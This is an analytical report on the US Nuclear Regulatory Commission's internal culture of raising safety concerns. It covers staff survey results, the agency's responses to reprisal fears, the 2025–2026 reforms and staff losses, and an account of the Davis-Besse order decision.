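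He also reported that in every year but one since he joined the Union in 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all nuclear plants combined. This may not mean that NRC employees were more afraid. Plant workers who distrust management can go to the NRC, but NRC employees have no comparable regulator apart from the Inspector General and a few other federal offices, so they may be more likely to call an advocacy group.

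### Errors in the Union's figures

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), a web summary of Lochbaum's report, states that only 15 percent of NRC employees would use the DPO programme. That figure is almost certainly the share who would *not* use it. In the survey results that the NRC published with its reprisal study, 16 percent of employees would not have used the programme in 2015, and about 62 percent would have used one of the formal channels. Lochbaum had written in August 2015 that a steady 15 percent would not use it, but his 2017 report contains the same reversal as the web summary.

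Some of his other figures need similar care:

- **The 39 percent who did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command in 2012.** This is everyone who did not agree with the statement, including people who chose the question mark. It is not comparable with the share of plant workers who reported fear. The NRC's own estimate, from both surveys together, was that about 20 percent of employees believed speaking up could result in reprisal.
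- **The 53 percent of the workforce whose co-workers would supposedly not use non-concurrence in 2013.** The Inspector General did not survey the workforce that year. Lochbaum cited an NRC document on the non-concurrence process that he also used for the experiences of people who had filed one, so the figure may describe only that small group.
- **The 15 to 18 percent of equal employment complaints that cited reprisal.** With about 19 formal complaints a year, this is about three complaints. Reprisal in this context usually means punishment for taking part in a discrimination case, which has nothing to do with nuclear safety.

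The corrections weaken the argument but do not refute it. The 13 percent of NRC employees who feared disclosing a violation in 2015 is still nearly twice the 7 percent at Davis-Besse, though that comparison may have limited value.

The NRC did not address the comparison with plants in its public reply. In 2018 a spokesman told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that the agency considered an open and collaborative work environment "critical to our success". He acknowledged that the study, which he described as part of a wider effort to build trust among the staff, had found opportunities to improve the environment for raising issues. The study contains a stronger defence, that the agency's scores had risen a long way since 1998 and that a belief in reprisal does not prove reprisal. But the NRC does not accept the second point as an excuse from licensees, since its policy is that workers must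 both be free to raise concerns and feel free to do so.

### The 20 percent rule of thumb

The fairest standard for judging the NRC is the one it described in its own study. The NRC has historically treated the matter as "potentially needing attention by licensee management" when 20 percent or more of a plant's employees indicate a fear of retaliation for raising concerns. The agency said this was not an absolute rule, and it did not specify which question to ask or how to count people who are unsure.

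Here are the NRC's own results against that line:

| Question | Year | Negative answers | Neutral or unsure | Negative answers against 20% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Can raise concerns or different opinions (FEVS) | 2016 | 20% | 15% | On the line |
| Can raise concerns or different opinions (FEVS) | 2017 | 17% | 14% | Below |
| Can disclose a violation (FEVS) | 2015 | 13% | 12% | Below |
| Would refuse to use a formal channel, out of fear | 2015 | 12% | 23% | Below |
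| Truth can go up the chain of command | 2015 | 36% combined | | Unclear |
| Can raise any concern | 2015 | 32% combined | | Unclear |
| Safe to speak up most of the time | 2015 | 23% combined | | Unclear |
| Had heard of a negative reaction to a differing view | 2015 | 20% | Not given | On the line, but second-hand |
| Management tries to prevent retaliation | 2015 | 15% | 36% | Below, but not a measure of fear |

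For three of the questions, the sources give only the share of employees who did not answer favourably, which combines unsure and negative answers. If about 15 percent were unsure, as in the FEVS, the negative answers would be roughly 21 percent on taking truth up the chain of command, 17 percent on raising any concern and 8 percent on whether it is usually safe to speak up. These estimates are rough because the unsure share may vary by question.

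Counting only negative answers, the NRC was close to the threshold and usually slightly below it. When unsure answers are included, it was above the threshold on every question about employees' own freedom to speak. Neither method is obviously right, because some employees who don't know whether their manager would punish them may keep quiet, just as those who expect punishment would, while others may be unsure only because the issue has never come up.

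A plant with these results would probably have attracted the NRC's interest, but it would not necessarily have received a chilling effect letter, as the members of Congress suggested it would. The rule of thumb calls only for possible attention from the plant's own managers. The NRC's managers had given their results some attention, since the reprisal study came out of their response to the 2015 surveys. Unlike them, though, a licensee's managers know the regulator may come back to check.

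Judging the NRC only by agency-wide averages is also more lenient than the way it judges plants, where it can find one department chilled even if most people at the site feel free to speak. Suppose that 40 percent of employees were afraid in offices employing a tenth of the NRC's staff, and 14 percent everywhere else. The agency's average would be about 17 percent, below the 20 percent that the NRC considers a possible problem at a plant, although some offices would be at twice that level. The reprisal study reported the results of these questions only for the agency as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its offices were in that position.

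## What the agency did with the results

NRC managers largely decide for themselves how to respond to the staff survey. Since 2008 they have responded with a task force, two agency-wide plans and a long study of reprisal, but much of this work led only to further reviews. The measure aimed most directly at reprisal was a procedure for employees who say they have suffered it. It was due in June 2015, but nearly four years later the NRC was still choosing how to set it up.

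### Who has to act

Managers have to respond to an ordinary audit by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General. For its 2021 audit, *NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the office asked them to report within 30 days on what they had done or planned to do about each recommendation. Their answers were subject to follow-up.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists no recommendations on its page for the 2015 staff survey, and the public record of its report for 2020 shows none either. The 2009 survey also seems to have led to no recommendations, and the follow-up consisted of commitments that the agency's own staff had made.

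There is a case for this, since an auditor can't tell from a low score what managers should do about it. But it also means that managers who do nothing don't have to explain why. Only the commissioners, who can give the staff orders, the EDO, who can assign tasks to offices, or Congress can require them to act or explain. All three have intervened since 2008.

The agency followed its usual process after the 2009 survey. Senior managers discussed the results at a meeting that November, and the EDO's office then asked every office and region to assess its own results and write an action plan. The Office of Enforcement led the work on agency-wide problems. This division of work makes sense because scores differ so much between offices, but it leaves most of the follow-up in internal documents. David Lochbaum had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to find out what the agency had done,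 and he waited nearly a year for the first records.

### The task force of 2008 and 2009

In April 2008 the commissioners asked for a task force on the NRC's internal safety culture, to report within three months of the next survey. They expected that survey by the end of the year, but it did not take place until May 2009. By then the task force had run focus groups, interviewed managers, collected anonymous comments online and studied other organisations, and the EDO had approved its five recommendations.

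The survey could only check decisions the agency had already made. In *Internal Safety Culture Update*, Borchardt (2010), the executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the survey generally supported the task force and that no recommendation needed to change.

The task force's findings and the survey results did agree on dissent. The task force had heard that employees who used the formal channels could face adverse consequences at work. In the survey, only 37 percent of employees believed that the DPO programme would not harm their careers, and 47 percent chose the "?" response.

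The survey results agreed less well with the task force's finding that staff were confused about what safety culture meant. Eighty-eight percent of respondents said they clearly understood the NRC's safety culture. Borchardt's staff called this result inconclusive because it came from a single question, whereas the task force had asked people to explain the term. That is reasonable, since people are often confident about terms they can't define, but it is hard to see what survey result would have led the staff to change a recommendation.

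| Task force recommendation | Progress by January 2010 |
|---|---|
| Include safety culture in the strategic plan and in performance management | New strategic plan due by the end of 2010 |
| Train staff in safety principles and interpersonal skills | First course for supervisors held; training for new employees planned |
| Evaluate how the agency finds and resolves its own problems | Contractor at work, to finish in 2010 |
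| Make offices keep their policies and procedures current | Staff considering options |
| Appoint a dedicated adviser or group on internal safety culture | Post filled in October 2009 |

The Office of Enforcement had one full-time position and $500,000 for this work in 2010. The new post, a safety culture programme manager, may have been the longest-lasting result. An official with that title was among the inspectors at the Palisades plant in 2026.

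Borchardt also promised that after each future survey the staff would fully assess what the NRC calls its open, collaborative working environment, beginning within a year of the final results.

### A plan for retaliation claims, and then a plan for trust

The assessment that followed the 2012 survey came out in October 2014, three months after the Chairman issued an order on the subject. Two of the assessment's five recommendations concerned retaliation. That December, the staff sent the Chairman a project plan in which they agreed to set up a process by 30 June 2015 for responding to retaliation claims.

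The NRC missed that deadline. When the Inspector General's contractor surveyed employees a few months later, fewer thought that managers tried to prevent retaliation than in 2012. The missing process may have had little to do with the drop, since most employees would not have known about the deadline.

In response to the 2015 survey, the EDO issued an Agency Action Plan in June 2016. Representatives of several offices and the employees' union had developed it around the theme of "fostering a greater climate of trust". It had three goals and six action items. One item was to "continue to develop and enhance activities" that address concerns about retaliation and chilling effects. This wording sets no end point, so nobody can say whether the agency completed the item.

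The Office of Enforcement believed that the agency had meant to include the unfinished work from 2014 in this new plan. The plan led to the reprisal study, *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (Pedersen, 2018). Pedersen sent it to the head of that office on 12 January, more than two years after the survey. The study noted, among other things, that the NRC still had no specific procedure for investigating reprisal against employees who raise concerns.

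### Seven suggestions out of nine

A working group assessed the study's nine options. On 19 June 2018 the EDO, Victor McCree, ordered action on seven of them in a memo, the NRC's *Tasking in Response to the Assessment of the Considerations Identified* (2018). The NRC had at first refused to give Lochbaum any of the study, but eight days after McCree's order it released most of the text, citing his memo.

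The NRC's later list of accepted options omits two, the advisory panel on personnel decisions and an annual award for people who support the raising of concerns. The NRC did not tell Congress why McCree left them out.

The panel seems the more serious omission. In its guidance to licensees, the NRC says that checking proposed personnel decisions for signs of retaliation is an effective way to prevent it. The owners of the Salem and Hope Creek plants set up a board to do this in 2004. Most of the options McCree accepted depend instead on communication, training or complaints after the event.

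NRC directives already required managers to make sure that personnel decisions were not retaliation for dissent, which may be why some members of the group behind the study thought a panel was unnecessary. But the Office of Enforcement could not tell how offices made sure that managers complied.

The loss of the award probably mattered less. The NRC created it in 2008 to encourage diverse views, and in 2016 broadened the criteria to cover the agency's values more generally. In both 2005 and 2009, 58 percent of employees thought the agency gave people positive recognition for raising differing views. The figure was again 58 percent in 2015, on what appears to be the same question.

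### The report to Congress

Section 109 of the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to report on the status of McCree's tasks but not to finish them. The Chairman, Kristine Svinicki, submitted the report on 9 April with her *Letter to the Honorable John Barrasso, et. al.* (2019).

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* has 13 entries under seven headings. The entries cover nine separate pieces of work, because a publicity campaign and a fact-finding process each appear under three headings.

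| Work | Status in April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Month-long campaign on dissent and whistleblower rights | Scheduled for that month |
| Assessment of the formal dissent channels | Complete |
| Neutral fact-finding process for retaliation claims | Options under discussion; decision due in June 2019 |
| Review of staff survey results from 2015 to 2017 | Complete |
| Proposed questions on reprisal for the next survey | Complete |
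| Review of training on the dissent channels | Due in April 2020 |
| Annual training for supervisors on whistleblower complaints | Due in December 2019 |
| Decision on a dissent subgroup within the diversity council | Complete, but the subgroup did not yet exist |
| Analysis of future survey results by that subgroup | Due in December 2020 |

The four completed items were two reviews, a proposal and a decision to form a group, and none would have changed much for an employee who was afraid to speak up. The staff had finished the proposal before McCree assigned it.

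The proposal came under the heading "Survey all employees to ask whether they believe they have experienced reprisal". The NRC marked both tasks under that heading as complete, although nobody had yet asked employees that question. The delay was partly beyond the agency's control, because the Inspector General decides what goes into the staff survey and had postponed the survey to fiscal year 2020. But the reprisal study had also suggested using the government-wide Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, and the NRC did not report to Congress that it had done so.

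The review of survey results also had a limited scope. A group of managers compared results from 2015 with those from 2016 and 2017, found neutral to slightly positive trends in employees' willingness to use the dissent channels, and so proposed nothing extra for the campaign. Because the comparison started in 2015, it missed the fall of about 7 points in that willingness since 2012.

The NRC had made progress on some of the unfinished work. In August 2018 the US Office of Special Counsel gave a training session at the agency on whistleblower rights and supervisors' duties, and the NRC assigned a recording to every supervisor who had not attended. The NRC revised its course on discrimination and retaliation law in 2024, and more than 95 percent of employees completed it that year.

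### What became of the fact-finding process

The study had suggested a comprehensive policy to prevent, identify, investigate and deal with reprisal. McCree accepted the working group's advice that a neutral fact-finding process would be enough. According to Utility Dive, he also told the group to agree on a strategy with him and get his approval before implementing the process. In April 2019 the staff were still preparing to brief senior leaders on the options.

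The fact-finding process probably became the human resources office's procedure for retaliation complaints, which the NRC mentioned in its DPO directive of July 2023. If so, employees got the procedure four to eight years after the original deadline.

In the reprisal study, the Office of Enforcement had warned that employees might see human resources as supporting management. The new procedure may also be narrower than the policy described in the study, which was to cover harassment by colleagues. The 2023 directive defines retaliation as an adverse personnel action, such as a lost promotion. That definition would not cover shunning by co-workers, though the separate procedure may use a broader one.

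### An ombudsman, recommended three times

The assessment of the dissent channels had more visible results. For it, the Office of Enforcement interviewed senior managers, people who had filed or decided cases, and outsiders from the industry and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The interviews and earlier reviews produced more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions.

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found that employees who had filed dissents and the managers who decided the cases had sharply different concerns. The employees mainly doubted that the dissent channels were effective, for instance that reviewers were objective or qualified. The managers were mainly concerned about the time and staff hours involved. Harrison called this the biggest challenge of the project, since the channels had to become more effective while using fewer hours.

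The NRC adopted several of the resulting recommendations in its 2023 directive. Deputies can now decide DPOs, senior-level advisers can chair panels, and a "tiger team" of experts can help assess a case at the start. The first two changes mainly address the managers' complaint by spreading the work among more people. Harrison hoped the tiger team would also reassure employees about the quality and objectivity of reviews.

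But Harrison expected expertise in handling people and conflict, which an ombudsman could provide, to help most. The ombudsman would coach the participants, seek informal solutions and ask everyone afterwards how the process had gone. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had ombudsmen. A consulting firm had recommended one for the NRC in 2010, apparently in the evaluation the task force had requested, and an internal NRC report repeated the recommendation in 2012.

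The 2023 directive assigns no duties to an ombudsman and does not list one among the people to whom employees can report reprisal. In 1996, the NRC suggested that licensees consider having one.

### After the 2020 survey

The NRC published an agency-wide plan in 2016 in response to the 2015 results. It does not appear to have published one in response to the 2020 results, although they were much worse. After the workshops for leaders, follow-up was mainly up to individual offices. In 2021 the NRC office responsible for equal employment opportunity trained staff to use the results and the FEVS in planning their actions.

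The agency was also trying to change its culture for other reasons. In 2020, according to the NRC, each office under the EDO adopted a transformation plan with strategies for a culture that would "embrace change and support further innovation". Employees had just given the agency low marks for how it handled change. Making them more receptive to change could have helped if managers also explained their decisions better, but it would not have addressed the concerns of employees who thought particular changes put safety at risk.

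### Did the follow-up work?

After the 2009 survey, the NRC's Region IV office in Texas held focus groups, whose participants thought the survey would do little or nothing to change the culture. Several had used the open door policy to talk to a manager about their own supervisor. In every case they described, the supervisor found out and promptly confronted them. Another participant said there was an unwritten policy that employees must not "non-concur", or formally object to a document under review.

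Lochbaum (2014) published these extracts in *NRC and Safety Culture* and presumably chose the most damaging. They come from a few people in one region. But the regional report called corrective action essential, and it followed the survey in which nearly every agency-wide score had risen to its highest level.

In 2009 the contractor attributed the high response rate partly to employees' belief that the agency would act on what they said. By 2015 few employees felt that the previous survey had led to significant action. The response rate had also fallen, and the Office of Enforcement thought dissatisfaction with the follow-up might be one reason. That explanation is uncertain, because the rate rose again in 2020 while opinions of management were getting much worse.

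The survey scores do not clearly show whether the agency-wide efforts worked. Eight categories fell significantly in the survey after the task force, fears of retaliation grew in the survey after the 2014 assessment, and nearly everything fell in the survey after McCree's memo. But the same years brought Fukushima, the conflict around Chairman Jaczko and the loss of nearly a quarter of the workforce, and scores might have fallen further if the agency had done nothing.

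The design of the measures makes it even harder to separate their effects. The campaign and most of the training were open to the whole agency, so there was no excluded group to use as a comparison. The offices' own action plans did differ, but comparing offices could credit a plan with a recovery that would have happened anyway. An office with an unusually low score in one survey will tend to do better in the next even if its managers change nothing, because part of the low score was due to chance.

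The best evidence that follow-up helped is probably the 2020 score for Differing Views Processes. The agency had spent two years reviewing and promoting these processes, and the category had one of the smallest falls in the survey. But it had also started from the lowest score of any category in 2015, so it had less room to fall. Some of its questions ask whether employees know the processes exist, and promotion could raise those scores without making employees less afraid to file a dissent.

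## Who decides whether the survey is held, and staff opinion since 2020

The last survey appears to have been the one in 2020. NRC employees filled it in nearly seven years ago, and the longest earlier gap between surveys was a little over four years. Since then the agency has been given a new mission and structure, come under White House review and shrunk by about 500 people. Evidence on whether its staff feel free to object has also become scarcer.

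### The Inspector General's choice

No law seems to require the survey, though the NRC's Office of the Inspector General has the power to hold it. The Inspector General Act allows the office to audit the NRC's programmes and obliges it to review regulations and report to Congress every six months. The Reports Consolidation Act of 2000 also requires a yearly list of the agency's most serious problems, according to the office's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). When Congress took up the NRC's study of reprisal in 2019, it asked only for a progress report.

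The Inspector General therefore decides whether and when to hold a survey. The office publishes an audit plan each October and can add urgent work during the year. The NRC's Chairman cannot stop a survey, and only Congress can require one.

Recent reports from the NRC Office of the Inspector General show no sign of a new survey. At the end of March 2026 the office had seven audits of the agency under way, covering plant restarts, enforcement, cybersecurity inspections, improper payments, recruitment and retention incentives, the digitisation of records and information security. The five management challenges it identified for the agency for fiscal year 2026 do not include staff culture or the treatment of dissent. The office gave no reason in these documents for the long gap since the last survey.

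A survey would fit the office's strategic plan for 2024 to 2028. The plan's long list of possible subjects for audits and investigations includes the NRC's internal safety culture, its handling of non-concurrences and DPOs, and its response to complaints of a chilled work environment. The plan does not commit the office to examining any subject on the list.

Money is one plausible reason for the gap. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Performance Report* (2025) lists a budget of $14.2 million and 58 full-time positions for the office's NRC work. In the six months to March 2026, the office issued only two reports on the NRC, the annual financial audit and the annual list of management challenges. The White House has proposed cutting the office's funds by 24.2 percent in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. Money is unlikely to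 be the whole explanation, though, since the office did find auditors to examine the digitisation of records.

The way the office measures its own performance may also discourage it from holding a survey. Each year it reports how many of its audits led to results such as corrective action, how many of its recommendations managers accepted and how many they completed within two years. The last two staff surveys do not appear to have produced any recommendations, so another one would do little to improve these scores, however useful its findings.

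NRC managers could commission a survey themselves, but employees would have more reason to doubt its confidentiality. The agency does not accept surveys commissioned by a plant's own managers when the plant has a chilled workplace, and it told Holtec to bring in outsiders.

### The government-wide survey

The FEVS should fill part of the gap. The NRC's *Employee Satisfaction Surveys* web page links to the agency's FEVS results for every year from 2011 to 2023. A notice there warns that the FEVS reports for 2012 to 2024 contain material inconsistent with two of President Trump's executive orders, one on diversity programmes and one on "gender ideology". Neither subject has much to do with fear of reprisal, and the NRC had kept the links.

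A yearly ranking of federal workplaces, which draws on FEVS answers about engagement, shows a fall in staff opinion. Lutz and Cole report that the NRC ranked first between 2007 and 2010 but 23rd out of 26 medium-sized agencies in 2023. Results in the Inspector General's surveys peaked in 2009, during the NRC's years in first place. The 2023 rank came before the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300, so those reforms cannot have caused it.

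The ranking is a crude measure, because an agency can drop several places when others improve. It also reflects how employees feel about their work in general, not whether they would challenge a manager. But in the Inspector General's surveys, employees who were unhappy at work also tended to doubt the agency's safety culture, so the fall from first place to near the bottom is some reason to expect worse answers to questions about speaking up.

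The US Office of Personnel Management cancelled the 2025 FEVS to revise the questionnaire and remove questions on diversity, equity and inclusion. The Inspector General's office had been using the survey to check its own employees' work-life balance, and had to drop that measure. The NRC therefore has no FEVS result for 2025, the year its staff went through the most upheaval. Later surveys cannot replace it, because people's memories of how they felt in 2025 will be affected by later events.

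### What staff have lived through

Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, an article for E&E News, described the changes among the agency's leaders. Together with official documents, it gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The ADVANCE Act requires a new mission statement that commits the NRC to efficient regulation |
| January 2025 | The commissioners approve the new statement |
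| February 2025 | Executive Order 14215 extends White House review of regulations to independent agencies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 tells the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, reorganise and reduce its staff |
| June 2025 | President Trump dismisses Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat |
| July 2025 | Commissioner Annie Caputo, a Republican, announces her resignation |
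| January 2026 | Most of the 112 employees who had accepted deferred resignation leave |
| June 2026 | The new organisational structure takes effect |

The NRC also fired its EDO and promoted Mike King, a long-serving employee, to the post.

Under the new mission statement, the NRC protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. *Mission Alignment* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, describes a programme of "culture reform" based on that statement. In its guidance, the agency tells staff to treat safety and security as the starting point for every decision, to keep decisions free from outside influence and to expect some mistakes. It also tells them to be timely, to set ambitious goals and to think in a "courageous and bold way". The NRC is writing these expectations into its procedures and individual performance plans, and it counts faster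 handling of differing views among the reforms.

Changes to performance ratings could matter more to a potential dissenter than the guidance does. Jennifer Golder, the NRC's chief human capital officer, told the commissioners at a public meeting on 5 May, the *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), that most staff had moved from a five-level rating scale to a three-level one. Supervisors must now review progress every quarter, and the government has told agencies to end rating inflation. More frequent conversations could help employees by revealing problems early. But dissenters have long worried about their ratings, and a non-concurrence can delay a document that both the employee and the supervisor have a deadline to finish.

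Some sources of help for employees have also weakened. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which can receive safety concerns directly from staff, to the minimum the law allows. A collective bargaining agreement no longer covers employees it once protected. In 2018 the union was one of the few bodies able to tell the agency about grievances over reprisal.

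### Who left

Between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, 510 permanent employees left the NRC and 59 joined. Two-thirds of the departures were retirements. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the losses included many senior executives and subject matter experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

The departures amount to about 390 a year, or roughly 14 percent of a workforce of about 2,800. Golder said the NRC had lost about 7 percent a year on average over the previous two decades, so people were leaving at about twice the usual rate. She expected the rate to return to normal in 2027.

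The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, looked at a slightly longer period in *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. GAO found that the NRC had lost about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, after allowing for new hires. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses, but by July 2026 it had used only the power to award performance bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000.

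NRC officials told the GAO that they needed to finish the reorganisation and a new workforce planning tool before they could make full use of these powers. The NRC had already delayed the tool several times. A hiring freeze until January 2026 had also kept the agency from replacing many of the people who left.

An engineer who was already eligible to retire might have left because of a new commuting requirement, a buyout or a loss of faith in the agency, and the personnel record would show a voluntary retirement in each case. Golder said that telework, stress and pay were the leading reasons for leaving in exit surveys throughout 2025 and into 2026. She gave no percentages, and "stress" could mean anything from an excessive workload to an argument over safety.

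### The dispute over the reforms

Supporters of the reforms think the old NRC was slow and that its staff were too attached to familiar methods. The former officials whom Lutz and Cole consulted complained that employees relied too heavily on written guidance and too little on engineering judgement. Some employees were confused or sceptical about risk-informed decisions and fell back on older, more rigid rules.

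The former officials also blamed the agency's leaders for voting slowly and communicating their policies inconsistently. One participant thought the NRC was near a "tipping point" at which hesitant employees would start to change their minds.

Some of this criticism comes from people who are not natural allies of the Trump administration. Crowell, a Democrat, said at the May briefing that the commissioners had been discussing many of the same workforce problems for years without much change. He wished the agency had "managed our own destiny a little bit better earlier on". King argued the announcement of the new structure had removed a major source of anxiety for staff. In February 2026 the NRC had quoted him saying the reorganisation would bring them "much-needed stability and certainty".

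Critics say the NRC has lost its independence. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, told Camacho that the agency made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. Energy Department officials sit on a board that oversees the reforms. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, thought political and industry influence on the regulator affected public safety. Steve Burns, who also chaired it under Obama, said White House review had made its rulemaking less transparent.

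A White House spokesperson replied that regulation had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades and that experienced NRC staff were carrying out the President's agenda. But some people who want a faster NRC also dislike the White House's review of its rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance pointed out that independent agencies such as the NRC had previously been exempt, partly because their rules require specialised expertise and partly to protect public trust. The review has also delayed a draft rule on fusion, which the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025 and the White House still had in February 2026.

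Both accounts can be true, since an agency can be slow and also not independent enough. But when an employee objects to a shorter review, a manager who thinks the main problem is resistance to change may see another example of it, while one who worries about political pressure may see a safety concern. Lutz and Cole want the NRC to emphasise that timeliness and efficiency "do not compete with safety excellence, but rather enable it". That is often true, because engineers who spend less time on trivial issues have more for serious ones. But managers who assume it is always true will find it hard to listen to someone who says that a particular deadline conflicts with safety.

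The evidence that candour has suffered is weaker than the evidence that independence has. Officials who ask a reporter for anonymity may fear punishment, but they may also be following the normal rules about talking to the press. Hanson lost his job after criticising cuts to the federal workforce, according to Camacho, and called his dismissal illegal. A commissioner's position is very different from an engineer's, but the NRC's own study of reprisal warned that stories about what happened to other people can keep staff quiet, and news of Hanson's dismissal probably spread quickly through the agency.

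The reforms could also reduce dissent in a more practical way, by limiting who sees draft rules. Someone at the NRC apparently told an outsider about the agency's unpublished review of the rule that radiation exposure be as low as reasonably achievable. The Inspector General investigated but could not identify the source. The NRC responded by limiting staff access to draft rules and to a shared storage location. This was a reasonable way to protect confidential drafts, but it could reduce the number of staff able to file a non-concurrence before the agency issues a rule.

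### The request for the dissents

Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, both Democrats, sent their request for the staff's dissents on 18 September 2026. In their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents affected by Executive Order 14300. They wrote that they supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of so many changes.

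The letter contains 17 requests. The request for dissents also covers the managers' responses, letters from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the commissioners' votes. In others, Kaptur and Murray asked how the NRC would notice unintended consequences and what would make it restore a requirement it had removed. They gave the agency 15 days, until 3 October, to answer, but as members of the minority party they could not compel it to.

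A full reply would show what employees objected to and whether managers addressed the substance of their objections. It would be much less useful for measuring how many employees disagreed. Formal dissents are rare, so even a handful about the reforms would be notable. If there were none, employees could have agreed with the changes, been afraid to object or never seen the drafts.

The rules on dissent make the numbers even harder to interpret, because employees cannot non-concur on a reorganisation and the agency does not count those who have their names taken off a document. The people who did file also face a risk, since they may have expected only colleagues to read their forms. Kaptur and Murray did not say whether the NRC could remove names from the forms.

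### What the remaining evidence can show

Without a new survey, outsiders have to rely on records that the NRC keeps for other purposes. The whistleblower figures in this table come from a letter to Congress by Chairman Ho Nieh, which the NRC published, and the other figures come from the May briefing.

| Evidence | Latest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit surveys | Telework, stress and pay are the main reasons for leaving | Covers only people who left, with no percentages given |
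| Discrimination cases | 16 in fiscal year 2025, with reprisal the most common basis | Usually concerns reprisal for a discrimination complaint, not for a safety concern |
| Employees contacting the civil rights office | Twice as many in 2025 as in 2024 | Could reflect worse treatment or greater willingness to seek help |
| Violations of a whistleblower law | None confirmed in fiscal year 2025 | Misses anything that nobody reported or proved |

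The doubling of contacts is the most interesting of these results, because employees can contact the civil rights office in confidence and without filing a case. But in 2025 staff also faced new telework rules, a tougher rating system and many departures, any of which could have led them to seek the office's advice.

An official told the commissioners that reprisal was again the most common basis for complaints in the first half of fiscal year 2026, and none of them asked about it. Their questions were mostly about hiring, retention and training. A week later, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the official record of the meeting's outcome, reported that the commissioners had identified "no requirements for staff action".

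King does plan to collect some opinions. Each NRC office has culture representatives, and he wants them to report on whether the agency is moving in "the desired culture direction". This could be quicker than a survey and might catch local problems that don't show up in an average. However, it depends on employees confiding in a colleague who reports to management, and the representatives would be judging progress toward a culture that the agency's leaders have already chosen. An employee who thinks the chosen direction is unsafe might be counted as someone who has not yet adapted.

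Many experienced people have left the NRC, some current officials believe it has lost its independence, and a few employees have filed complaints. This evidence doesn't show whether 10 percent or 40 percent of staff are afraid to speak up, or whether that share has risen since 2020. It also doesn't show which offices have a problem, which would be especially useful to know now because the NRC has just combined many of its offices and given them new managers.

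Even a new survey would be hard to compare with the last one, because so many people have left. Suppose that 70 percent of 3,000 employees felt free to speak up, and that 500 people then left, of whom only half felt free. Of the 2,500 who remained, 1,850, or 74 percent, would feel free. The score would rise 4 points without anyone changing their mind. The Inspector General's contractor would probably report the rise as statistically significant, and managers might take it as proof that the culture reforms were working.

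The contractor could partly correct for this by comparing only the answers of employees who joined the NRC before 2020 with the same group's answers in that year's survey, although some of the group would have left. It could not separate the effects of the reforms from those of the pandemic or the earlier loss of morale, because the Inspector General held no survey between them. A survey would therefore be most useful if the office repeated it within a year or two. The first round would show how many employees are afraid now, and the second would show whether the new procedures, managers and deadlines are raising or lowering that number.

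## Whether a regulator's own culture affects safety

Another survey of NRC staff would matter to the public only if the attitudes it measures affect how well the agency regulates. The Inspector General's surveys are based on the assumption that they do, but include no comparison of the scores with the quality of inspections or the condition of plants.

The assumption that a regulator's own culture affects safety rests largely on regulatory failures such as the NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse plant, the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and Japan's oversight of Fukushima Daiichi. In all three cases, people inside the regulator had seen signs of trouble before the public did. But the evidence that staff were afraid to speak up comes mainly from the 737 MAX case, where it dates from after the crashes.

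### Davis-Besse

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the most serious safety issue the US commercial nuclear industry had faced since Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the reactor three months before it shut down for the inspection that led to the corrosion's discovery, but they never issued the order. The Inspector General reported on that decision on 30 December 2002, and Arora (2013) reproduced the report in *Davis-Besse*, an email about the plant.

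The staff were worried about cracks rather than corrosion. Operators of four other reactors had found cracks in the steel nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack running all the way around a nozzle could let the nozzle shoot out, and the reactor would then lose cooling water. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November only Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, had neither agreed to the deadline nor received an extension. It wanted to run the reactor until 30 March.

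The NRC had good reason to expect cracks, since they had been found in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer. According to the draft order, FirstEnergy had not justified running past the deadline. The agency's lawyers and the EDO approved the draft, and it went to the commissioners on 21 November.

About six days later, a senior manager phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could offer anything to persuade the NRC not to issue the order. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take some other precautions. On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether a nozzle failure or other serious event was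 likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was not.

Under the draft order, FirstEnergy had to show that the nozzles were sound, but the question in the second vote in effect required anyone who still wanted a shutdown to argue that an accident was likely within weeks.

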